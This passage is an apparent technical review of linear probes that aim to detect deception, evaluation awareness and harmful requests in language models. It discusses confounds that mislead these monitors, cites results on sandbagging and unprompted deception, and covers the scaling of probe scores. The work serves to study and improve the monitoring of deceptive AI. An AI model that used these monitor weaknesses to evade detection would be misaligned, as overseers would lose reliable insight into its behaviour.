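The first and third probes learned from data in which an instruction determined the label, and they scored below chance when both answers followed the persona prompt. Cundy and Gleave had trained their probe on true and false answers to identical prompts, so it could not have learned to separate them by the prompt alone, and its performance hardly changed. It also performed well in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, with AUROCs of 0.934 and 0.955. These results fit the explanation that differences between prompts mislead probes.

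But a shared prompt in training is not enough to make a probe stable. The probe for simple facts was also trained with one, in which a user asked the model to state a fact and the researchers then inserted a true or a false one. That probe was stable in Llama but fell to 0.215 in Gemma 4.

The low scores also can't come from the prompt alone. If a probe's score depended only on the prompt, both answers would get the same score under a shared prompt, and the AUROC would be 0.5. Cooney's probe had an AUROC of 0.328 under the persona prompt and 0.991 under the assistant prompt, so its score must depend on how the answer relates to the prompt. A helpful assistant would give the true answer, while a conspiracy theorist would not. A probe that responds to obedience, or to how expected an answer is, would therefore rank the true answer high under the assistant prompt and low under the persona prompt.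 Both conditions contain inserted answers that the model would not have written itself, so the control also rules out insertion alone as the reason the probes failed.

### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

von Klinski and colleagues then built three small datasets, in each of which the truth is at odds with one possible confound.

The confound in one dataset is likelihood, or how probable the model finds an answer. Models tend to find true answers more probable. Even in the original persona data, where each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, the true answer was more probable in 83% of pairs. To reverse this, the researchers gave the model a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. The prompt contains sixteen rounds, most of them answered wrongly, then asks whether 11 is prime and notes that it is. The wrong answer, "No", is now more probable than the right one, and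 the wrong answer is likewise more probable in every other pair in the dataset.

For persona belief, the model plays a character called Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so neither 42 nor 13 violates an instruction. The answer 42 is true but contradicts Nora's belief.

The compliance test uses a formatting rule. In one example, the system prompt requires a number in square brackets, and the question is 7 + 6. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so bracket shape alone does not indicate which answer is true.

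| Training examples for the probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill: facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill: characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Cooney: replies to "Did you lie?" after instructed answers | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy: true and false answers after the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
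| Simple facts in chat format, true or false | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |

On the compliance test, again with Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, so they ranked a wrong sum in the right brackets as more honest than a right sum in the wrong brackets. The exception, which Goldowsky-Dill's group had built from a single pair of answers to "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956. But it scored only 0.196 on the original persona data and 0.000 on persona belief, so its ranking was often reversed and its good result on the compliance test means little.

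Von Klinski and colleagues think that these confounds explain at least part of the failures under persona prompts, but two results in their tables limit that explanation. Cundy's probe did worst of all on the compliance test in Llama but still scored 0.901 under the persona prompt. It reads the final token of the answer, which in the compliance test may be the bracket itself, so the test may exaggerate how much the probe relies on obedience elsewhere. Cooney's probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests in Gemma 4 but only 0.171 under the persona prompt. The researchers infer from this second result that there are further confounds they have not found.

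### A repaired probe

The researchers built a new probe by adding one kind of example to the training set of simple facts. For example, the system prompt reads, "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert "Yes" as an answer labelled honest and "No" as one labelled deceptive. The false answer now follows the instruction, and the model gives it more than 99% of the combined probability of the two answers. The other two thirds of the training set, which contain plain and negated statements, have no such conflict, so neither obedience nor likelihood can predict the label across the whole set.

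In Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.980 with separate prompts, 0.976 under the shared persona prompt and 1.000 on each of the three tests. In the Gemma models, it scored at least 0.900 on the persona data. The persona results are better evidence than the perfect scores on likelihood and compliance. No personas appeared in training, but the training data set those two properties against the truth in much the same way as the tests did.

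The researchers also changed the original fact probe step by step, which shows where the improvement came from.

| Version of the probe | Shared persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, final token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Plain statements, end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat format, end-of-turn token | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| With the conflicting instructions added | 0.976 | 1.000 |

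Most of the gain on personas came from reading the end-of-turn token, a marker that follows every complete answer. The conflicting instructions closed most of the remaining gap and accounted for the whole change on compliance. Leaving out the questions about chemical symbols and using only those about cities and translations made almost no difference.

Several confounds remain untested. The study discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong, so what is true and what the assistant believes coincide throughout the persona data. The probe may track either, and we don't know whether it would flag an honest mistake. It was also tested only on explicit statements, so we don't know how it responds when a model misleads by leaving something out. All personas came from a system prompt and all conversations had a single turn, whereas models often drift into another persona over a long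 conversation. The probe did worst on personas from fiction. In Gemma 3, its AUROC for a wizard from Harry Potter was only 0.693 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text of language models describes such worlds in so much detail that facts about them mix with facts about ours.

### Does the prompt reveal intent?

Natarajan and colleagues interpret the influence of prompts differently. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B using Goldowsky-Dill's design, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. They measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained.

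| Factor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. They argue that instructions capture an intent to deceive and facts only supply content, so changing the instruction changes the kind of intent the probe detects. On this view, the method works because it depends on the prompt.

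To support this, they wrote instruction pairs for sixteen kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment and forgery. Across ten test datasets, the probe with the default instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689, while the best new probe for each dataset averaged 0.797. The second figure is inflated because the researchers picked the best probes using the test data, but the selection isn't just noise. When they chose the best of the sixteen probes on one half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also generated new test data for each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the default probe on 12 of the 16 kinds.

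These findings show that the wording of the instruction matters and that some wordings suit some datasets, but not that the probe detects intent. Each fact appears in both classes, so its content largely cancels out, as in the example with the whale and the copper. Replacing the facts should therefore have little effect, whether the remaining difference between the classes reflects an intention or only the presence of an instruction. The shares also depend on how widely each factor varied, and the experiment on Gemma covered only three layers. The generated test data have the original problem too, because prompts told the model whether to deceive.

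One error that Natarajan and colleagues examined suggests that a probe may respond to obedience. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions about outright lies did not. The researchers suspect that the default probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the compliance test, in which probes scored whichever answer followed the rules as honest.

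Researchers can separate intent from instruction only if they define intent without referring to the prompt. Jayabahu notes that if intent means that the prompt asked for a lie, the labels for intent and instruction are identical by definition, and no result could distinguish them.

One way to test whether a probe detects the prompt is to keep the deceptive instruction fixed and compare cases where the model obeys with cases where it refuses. A probe that detects the instruction would give both the same score. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that failed lies got the same scores as successful ones, and interprets this as better evidence of prompt detection than of intent detection. The result does not rule out intent detection, because a model can try to lie and fail. A clean comparison would need evidence that the model decided against lying, for example from its reasoning.

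Jayabahu tried a similar comparison with the model's own answers in the game, training each probe on four wordings of the instructions and testing whether it ranked lies above refusals to lie under a fifth. Only two of the five wordings produced at least 25 lies and 25 refusals, and the AUROCs at the final layer were 0.607 and 0.080. Neither probe detected lying reliably, and the gap between them is hard to interpret because they had different training data. The test requires more trials when the model is more obedient. If a model obeys on a share p of trials, researchers need about 25/(1 − p) trials to collect 25 refusals, which is 100 trials at 75% obedience and 2,500 at 99%.

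Another option is to use a deceptive instruction that the model has no reason to follow, such as one inside a letter it has to translate. The probe's score should stay low if it detects intent and rise if it detects the instruction.

The opposite case, in which a model has the intent but no instruction, matters most for monitoring. The near-chance result on sandbagging model organisms counts against the idea that probes detect intent, unless those models had only learned a habit of failing and had no intent to detect. Jayabahu also cites Panfilov and colleagues, who trained probes on instructed lies and applied them to models that deceived without instruction after fine-tuning. The probes separated deceptive from honest answers in one model and failed in another.

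## Can a probe be reading format or vocabulary?

Even without an instruction to lie or to be honest, a prompt contains many cues. An exam question with four lettered options differs from a casual message in length, layout and vocabulary, and the model's activations reflect all of these differences. Such cues become confounds when researchers take each class from a different dataset, because every habit of the datasets' creators then varies with the label, including habits nobody has noticed.

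A linear probe can often tell which dataset a conversation came from. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B to identify which of three collections of chatbot conversations a conversation belonged to. With the chatbot's replies hidden and obvious markers removed, the probe was right 72.5% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The number of turns alone gave only 36.4%, so most of the information was in what the users wrote. All three collections contain ordinary conversations, which presumably resemble each other more than a benchmark resembles a chat log, so a probe could probably tell a benchmark from a chat log even more easily.

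A single dataset can have the same problem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset that mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model gets the easy questions right and can't know the answers to the others, so a probe for correct answers may only detect that a question mentions 2025. The remedy is to add obscure questions about the past that the model gets wrong.

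### Three kinds of reasoning from three benchmarks

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined the claim that language models represent different kinds of reasoning differently. They took 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks. They used LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (drawing necessary conclusions from premises), the school science questions in ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from observations), and αNLI for abduction (looking for the best explanation). They labelled each task by the benchmark it came from, as is common in this field.

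At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, a logistic regression on the last token of the prompt identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out tasks. A probe for the benchmark's name necessarily also reached 100%, because its labels were the same. The researchers then tried to control for format.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, all tasks | 100% | 33.3% |
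| Activations, only tasks with four answer options | nearly 100% | 50% |
| Number of answer options alone | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Activations after removing benchmark, number of options and response length | about 33.5% | 33.3% |

αNLI offers two answers and the other benchmarks offer four. When the researchers left out αNLI, every task had the same number of options and the probe still worked, so it can't have relied on that number alone. LogiQA and ARC also differ in topic, vocabulary and the use of background passages. The 33.3% for the number of options is puzzling, though. A rule that labels every two-option task as abduction and every four-option task as deduction gets two thirds of a balanced set right. The low figure probably reflects a problem with the fit rather than a weak cue.

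Sahoo's group got the last row by predicting each activation from the three format features and subtracting the prediction. The result doesn't establish their conclusion that format explains the entire separation. A regression whose inputs identify the benchmark predicts roughly the average activation for that benchmark. After the subtraction, all three classes have almost the same average, so a logistic regression fits its training data best with weights near zero. The same would happen if the model had three separate modes of reasoning, because each kind of reasoning comes from its own benchmark here.

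Sahoo's group acknowledges that this step may remove genuine signal and suggests removing only the number of options and the response length. The result would still be ambiguous, because every item with two options is an abduction item, and response length may depend on how the model reasons. A better test would draw different kinds of reasoning from a single benchmark with a uniform layout. Until someone runs that test, the 100% result doesn't favor either explanation.

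### Harmful words and harmful phrasing

Probes for harmful requests often rely on format or vocabulary too, and researchers have tested for this by rewriting the requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmless requests from one dataset and harmful ones from another. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out requests from the same two datasets, but a simple classifier based on word counts, with no access to activations, usually exceeded 95%. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on new datasets. A probe for Llama-3.1-70B trained on ForbiddenQuestions recognised only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a benchmark for the same kind of content.

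The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 79% of the harmless versions of HarmBench requests. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, the classifier flagged 2%. The classifier had therefore learned the phrasing of the harmful requests.

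The probes had also learned vocabulary. Their false-positive rates were 40% to 80% on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. When asked directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The models could tell the difference, but the probes didn't learn to use it because few of the harmless training examples looked like harmful ones.

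### Crossing format with context

Evaluation awareness is harder to study because tests and ordinary use differ in so many ways. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (ICLR 2026), Devbunova used a two-by-two design to separate a prompt's origin (a test or ordinary use) from its format (benchmark or free-form).

The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, the usual training data. The paired probe was trained on all four groups. The table shows how often each probe, applied to layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, flagged a prompt as a test.

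| Prompts | Origin | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | test | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | test | free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages from ShareGPT, a chat collection | ordinary use | free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | ordinary use | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

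The standard probe's output followed the format in every row. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova selected chat messages that matched the benchmark questions in length (before matching, the medians were 113 characters for the messages and 248 for the questions). Formal language can't explain it either. The probe flagged almost none of the messages when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone but left them free-form, and 88% to 91% when DeepSeek-V3 also put them in benchmark format.

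Some early rewrites accidentally included an answer, and the probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the benchmark-format messages until Devbunova removed the answers. So the probe seems to respond to something more specific than lettered options, perhaps the look of an unanswered question.

The 0% on MuTual is weaker evidence because Devbunova used only the opening turn of each dialogue, without the task that makes it a test. A person who saw only that turn probably wouldn't recognise it as a test either.

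The paired probe may have learned to detect where a prompt came from, although *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) interprets its success as the recovery of a genuine context signal. All the ordinary prompts came from ShareGPT and all the test prompts came from elsewhere, so the source still predicted the label perfectly. The held-out prompts came from the same sources. Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 safety-test prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe flagged any of them. If the paired probe had learned to recognise tests in general, it should have flagged some. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) likewise found that surface form largely predicts the labels used to score evaluation-awareness probes.

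### What a perfect score at the input embedding shows

Before the first layer, a model looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its input embedding. This vector does not depend on the surrounding tokens, so a probe that succeeds on these embeddings is using information from individual words that the model has not yet combined.

In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 1B to separate positive from negative adjectives in simple sentences, averaging over the tokens. Accuracy was already 100% at the input embedding and stayed at or near that level through the rest of the model. None of the test adjectives appeared in training, but the probes could still rely on vocabulary because words with similar meanings, such as "glorious" and "wonderful", have similar embeddings.

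If a probe already scores perfectly at the embedding, a perfect score at layer 20 is no evidence of further computation. The layer 20 probe may be using the same cue, or it may be using a richer representation of sentiment, if the model has built one by then. Telling which requires testing it on examples whose words and overall meaning disagree.

Leung created such examples with negation, so that "not wonderful" counted as negative and "not terrible" as positive. A linear probe on averaged embeddings can't solve this because it gives each word a fixed score, and "wonderful" would have to score higher than "terrible" without "not" and lower with it. Accuracy was exactly 50% at the embedding, then rose to 88% at layer 5 and 100% at layer 8, so the model had combined the two words by that depth. These accuracies don't show which parts of the model did this.

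Chance accuracy at the embedding doesn't rule out surface cues, however, because the result depends on which tokens the probe reads. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for concepts such as ambition on pairs of short texts with the same sentence structure. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy for ambition was about 50% using the embedding of the last token but 87% using the average over all tokens, so checking only the last token would have missed the cues in the vocabulary.

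The experiment on kinds of reasoning has the same weakness. All its prompts end with the same words, so the last token's input embedding is identical in every prompt and a probe on it performs at chance. Attention then carries information about topic and layout to that token. Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose to 100% by layer 32. The model may be gradually forming a concept of each kind of reasoning, but a probe that detects benchmark format would show the same rise.

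Averaging also has limits, because it discards word order and can dilute a cue in a long text. When Abdelwahab and colleagues used averages on 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed the concept, the score no longer rose and fell with the concept.

### A probe that beats text classifiers

Some probes are more accurate than the wording of a prompt would seem to allow. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before the model writes its reply, whether a request to an AI agent needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it changes anything, such as a booking. Half of the 1,600 training requests came from scenarios that each included all eight combinations of these answers, so the topic revealed little about them. The other half came largely from benchmarks associated with particular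 combinations.

On 920 ordinary test requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three answers right 94.02% of the time. Three classifiers given only the text reached 83% to 86%, so the wording alone was enough for most requests. Choo's group therefore created 220 requests with misleading wording. One request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the agent must check live stock, but the answer is in the request.

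In the table below, each middle column covers only the requests meant to mislead on that column's property. The last column covers all 220 requests and requires three correct answers.

| Classifier | Outside information | Processing | Change | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and word pairs | 61.04% | 44.29% | 79.45% | 38.64% |
| The same plus short character sequences | 64.94% | 44.29% | 76.71% | 35.91% |
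| E5, a model that turns a sentence into a vector | 55.84% | 55.71% | 75.34% | 37.27% |
| Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 72.73% | 67.14% | 97.26% | 60.45% |

The probes scored 34 percentage points lower than on ordinary requests, so misleading words affected them too. But they still beat the best text classifier by 22 points, and probes on three other models scored between 58% and 62%. The activations evidently gave the probes information that the three text classifiers missed.

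The probe could still be reading a surface cue. A model computes a prompt's activations from its text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe that reads only the prompt. Beating three particular classifiers therefore shows only that the probe is not limited to what those three can extract. A classifier based on word counts, for example, can't use a verb that never appeared in the training requests. A language model represents "book" and "reserve" similarly, so a probe trained on a few booking verbs could recognize others while still only detecting verbs. E5 also captures similar meanings, but its single vector may not preserve which verb makes the request and which is part of a title.

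The results are compatible with this explanation. The probes beat the best text classifier by 18 points on whether a request changes something, 11 on processing and 8 on outside information. Choo and colleagues label whether a request changes something by its literal verb, so "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user is likely to book one. A probe can therefore match these labels by identifying the right verb.

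The misleading requests also cover only the cues that their creators thought of. GPT-5 wrote the requests and Claude Sonnet 5 checked them, and other regularities in style may remain. Choo's group describes the results as a targeted stress test, not a full measure of robustness.

### When format is part of the concept

The number of answer options has nothing to do with whether a problem requires deduction. But it can be good evidence that someone is running a test. Suppose that 1% of a model's prompts are tests, that half of the tests use lettered options, and that one ordinary prompt in a thousand does. Among prompts with lettered options, the share of tests is then

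0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

so a model that treats such a prompt as a test would usually be right.

Whether format is a confound therefore depends on what the probe is meant to measure. Devbunova's standard probe flagged 94.5% of rewritten chat messages. These are false positives if the probe is meant to detect where a prompt came from. But many may be correct if it is meant to detect whether the model represents the prompt as a test, because a chat message rewritten as a multiple-choice question looks like a test. The study's labels record only each prompt's origin, so they can't show how the model represented it.

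One way to check whether a probe responds only to format would be to keep the format of a test and change what it implies. For example, a student might paste in a multiple-choice question and explain that it is homework. If the probe tracks the model's judgement that it is being tested, the score should be lower with the explanation than without it, provided that the model believes the student. A pure format detector would give nearly the same score in both cases. Another check would use tests that look like ordinary work, which a format detector would miss.

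Some cues can't be removed without changing the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses records of staff working with the programming tool Claude Code to separate the task's effect on a model's awareness of being tested from the environment's effect. Developers can make an artificial environment more realistic, but many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in ordinary use. A model could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

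## Why can't raw scores from two probes be compared directly?

Suppose that a developer runs a deception probe and a test-awareness probe on the same conversation, and that they return 2 and 10. The larger number does not show that test awareness is the stronger concept, because each probe has its own scale. Multiplying a probe's weights and offset by a positive number k gives

(kw)·h + kb = k(w·h + b) = ks

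The score keeps its sign, so every decision at a threshold of 0 stays the same. The examples also keep their order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But every nonzero score changes, and so does the probability that logistic regression computes from it.

For example, the weight vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 4) point in the same direction but have lengths 1 and 5. With an offset of 0 and the activation h = (2, 1), the first probe gives a score of 2 and the second gives 10. A sigmoid converts these scores to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.99995, or odds of about 7 to 1 and 22,000 to 1, although both scores carry the same information.

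If the classes overlap, fitting a logistic regression gives the weight vector the length that makes the predicted probabilities best fit the training labels. But a linear rule can usually separate a probe's training data perfectly, and then the data do not determine a length.

### Why logistic regression can lack a finite solution

Let m be the probe's score for a training example, with the sign reversed if the example is negative, so that m is above 0 when the probe is right. The loss for the example is log(1 + e^(−m)). If the probe is right about every example, multiplying its weights by k > 1 turns each m into km and lowers every loss. At m = 2 the loss is 0.127, and at m = 10 it is 0.00005. The total loss therefore keeps falling toward zero as the weights grow, but never reaches it. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) gives a short proof along these lines. If the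 probe had to get even one example wrong, the weights would stop growing, because the loss for that example rises from 2.1 at m = −2 to 10 at m = −10.

Perfect separation is normal for probes, since activations often contain more numbers than there are training examples. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on at most 450 prompts, with 3,584 to 5,120 numbers per activation. Perfect separation can also occur when activations contain fewer numbers than there are examples. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, prove that for large samples of normally distributed features, the ratio of features to examples has a sharp boundary above which, with probability one, logistic regression has no finite solution.

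Something other than the data must therefore limit the length of w, usually a penalty on large weights. The scikit-learn library minimises half the squared length of w plus C times the summed loss, so a small C means a strong penalty. For two one-dimensional training examples, a positive one at 1 and a negative one at −1, the best weight satisfies w(1 + e^w) = 2C.

| C | Score of the positive example | Probability |
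|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 7.84 | 0.9996 |

All four probes classify both examples correctly. The size of the training set also affects the scale, because C multiplies a sum over examples. Training on 100 copies of each example at C = 1 gives the same weight as training on one copy at C = 100. Tsatsos used C = 1, while *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used C = 0.1. Even on identical data, these settings would give different scales.

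Stopping the training early also limits the length. Without a penalty, gradient descent with small steps brings the weight in this example to about log(2t), where t is the number of steps times the step size. That is 5.3 at t = 100 and 9.9 at t = 10,000. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that the length also grows without limit in the general case, even though the direction settles. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes for high-stakes conversations for up to 200 epochs (passes through the data), with early stopping set at 50 epochs for the averaging probe and 10 for one that weights tokens by their scores. The lengths of these probes may therefore partly reflect when training stopped.

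### Separation, activation size and pooling

One probe's scores can be larger than another's because the activations provide stronger evidence about its concept. If two equally common classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread and are d standard deviations apart, the correct log-odds for an average positive example are d²/2. A concept with d = 2 then has a typical score of 2, and a concept with d = 4 has a typical score of 8. But a regularization penalty, or a fit without a finite solution, can easily hide this difference.

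The other causes have little to do with the strength of the evidence. Activations tend to grow with depth because each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains the growth with a simple model in which each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up on average, so the total has a length of about √L. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports measured growth by a factor of 4.3 across the analysed layers of GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

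Larger activations affect the scores differently depending on the method. Suppose a later layer's activations were an earlier layer's multiplied by four, and researchers fitted a new probe to them.

| Method | Score gap between the classes at the later layer |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty, overlapping classes | unchanged |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | larger, as if C were 16 times as large |
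| Logistic regression on standardised activations | unchanged |
| Difference of means | 16 times as large |
| Difference of means, scaled to length 1 | 4 times as large |

The difference of means grows by 16 because both the weights and the activations are four times as large.

Standardising means subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. It can also change the direction of a probe trained with a penalty on large weights. For a change of one standard deviation in a coordinate to move the score by 1, the weight must be 0.1 if the standard deviation is 10, and 10 if it is 0.1. A squared penalty is 10,000 times as high for the larger weight, so without standardising, the probe relies more on coordinates with large standard deviations. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* stores the means and standard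 deviations with each probe, because the weights are only meaningful together with them. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier work fitted probes to raw activations, although the variances can differ substantially between layers.

Pooling, the step that combines token scores into one, changes the scale again. If 100 tokens have independent scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their average is usually within 0.2 of zero, while their maximum is about 2.5. For the probe that weights tokens by their scores, rescaling the probe's weights can even change the order of texts, and therefore the AUROC. In the version McKenzie's group used, each token counts in proportion to e^(s/5), where s is its score. A text with token scores of 5 and 0 then gets a combined score of 3.7, below the 4 for a text with scores of 4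 and 4. If we multiply the probe's weights by five, the first text gets 24.8 and the second gets 20.

### What goes wrong when the scales differ

A common shortcut is to run several concept probes and treat the concept with the highest score as the model's state. Suppose a deception probe and a test-awareness probe both average 0 on ordinary conversations, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 4. If a conversation scores 2 for deception and 3 for test awareness, the shortcut picks test awareness, even though that score is less than one standard deviation above average and the deception score is four above. Fitting all the concepts in one multi-class classifier puts their scores on a common scale, but it assumes that exactly one concept applies, and a model can lie while recognising that it is being tested.

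Averaging raw scores gives more influence to the probe with the longer weight vector. If two probes for the same concept have independent errors and each separates the classes by one standard deviation, each has an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging their scores on the same scale gives an AUROC of 0.84, but if one weight vector is five times as long as the other, averaging the raw scores gives only 0.80.

McKenzie and colleagues averaged a probe's output with that of a language model acting as a classifier, and acknowledged that this assumes comparable scales. A score of 0.7 can mean different things in the two outputs, even though both lie between 0 and 1. The probes tended to underestimate the stakes compared with the labels, and their calibration varied between datasets. The combination still often beat either method alone, so averaging can help even when the scales don't match. To find the probe's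 least certain cases, the researchers chose scores near the median instead of near 0.5, because this works whatever the scale.

Comparing raw scores across layers can also mislead. If a probe's weight vector has length 1 and the probe has no offset, its score is the length of the activation times the cosine of the angle between the activation and the probe's direction. If the activation is 4.4 times longer at a later layer and the angle stays the same, a score of 2 becomes 8.8. Even higher accuracy at the later layer would not show that the layer computes the concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that a layer may only retain information from many layers earlier.

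### Four ways to rescale

Dividing the weights and the offset by the length of the weights turns the score into a signed distance from the probe's boundary. This makes the two probes at the start of this section identical and requires no further data. But it does not correct for the size of the activations, and it discards the useful information in the length of the weights. Researchers can also scale the activations to length 1. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that this barely reduced accuracy and that activation length alone predicted the concepts at close to chance. The scores still lack a common scale across concepts, because activations vary more along some directions than others.

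The other methods solve that problem by comparing a score with the scores in some reference population.

| Method | Rescaled score | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit length | s divided by the length of w | activations have comparable sizes and spreads |
| Standardising | (s − mean) / standard deviation | the reference set has the right mix of examples |
| Percentile | share of benign examples that score lower | the benign examples resemble ordinary use |
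| Fitted probability | 1/(1 + e^(−(as + c))), with a and c fitted to labelled data | the labels are right and the concept is as common as in use |

A standardised score can depend heavily on the proportion of positive examples in the reference set. Suppose that raw scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, with a mean of 0 for negative examples and 4 for positive ones. If half the reference set is positive, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 2.24, so a raw score of 4 becomes 0.9 after standardising. If only 1% is positive, the same raw score becomes 3.7. Two probes standardised on the same conversations can therefore still differ in scale if one concept is common there and the other is rare.

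Percentiles on benign data avoid this problem and are easy to interpret, since only 1% of benign examples score above the 99th percentile. But they measure how unusual a score is, not how likely the concept is. With 1,000 benign examples, they also can't distinguish between scores above the highest benign score. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), which fits a separate probe for each biological concept in a model of protein structure, sets thresholds at percentiles of the scores and treats the results as rankings.

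Fitted probabilities are the natural choice for judging which concept is more likely to be present, but they need labels and a realistic base rate. If half the calibration set is positive but only 1% of real cases are, a fitted probability of 0.9 corrects to odds of 9 × 1/99, or a probability of about 0.08. Percentiles are probably better for a monitor limited to a fixed number of false alarms. All three methods can fail when the data change, even for a single probe.

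### Why cosine similarity can mislead

Researchers who want to know whether two probes detect the same thing often compare their directions instead of their scores. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of the weight vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

where |u| and |v| are their lengths. The length no longer matters, but the result still depends on the units of the coordinates, and it gives every coordinate the same importance.

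Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. But most of the variation in both scores comes from the first coordinate, so the scores have a correlation of 0.83. Conversely, the weights (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, 1) have a cosine of 0.83, but their scores have a correlation of −0.8.

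Tsatsos ran into both difficulties when comparing models. For each of four base models, he took the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one and measured its angle to the corresponding direction in two models derived from that base. In the raw coordinates of one model family, the cosine of this angle ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the training split, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it. After he divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, the cosines were stable and the angles were 17° to 35°.

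Yet the angles were a poor guide to whether a probe would still work. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar alarming words, the AUROC of the frozen probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If the classes were round clouds of equal size and rotation were the only loss, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation d, which is 87% at 30°. In the four models trained on another model's reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98%, in each case more than the angle predicted. Part of the rotation may be in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, which don't affect the score.

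### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Weighting the comparison by how activations vary in the data gives the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Since uᵀΣv is the covariance of the two probes' scores, the whole expression is simply the correlation between their scores on that data.

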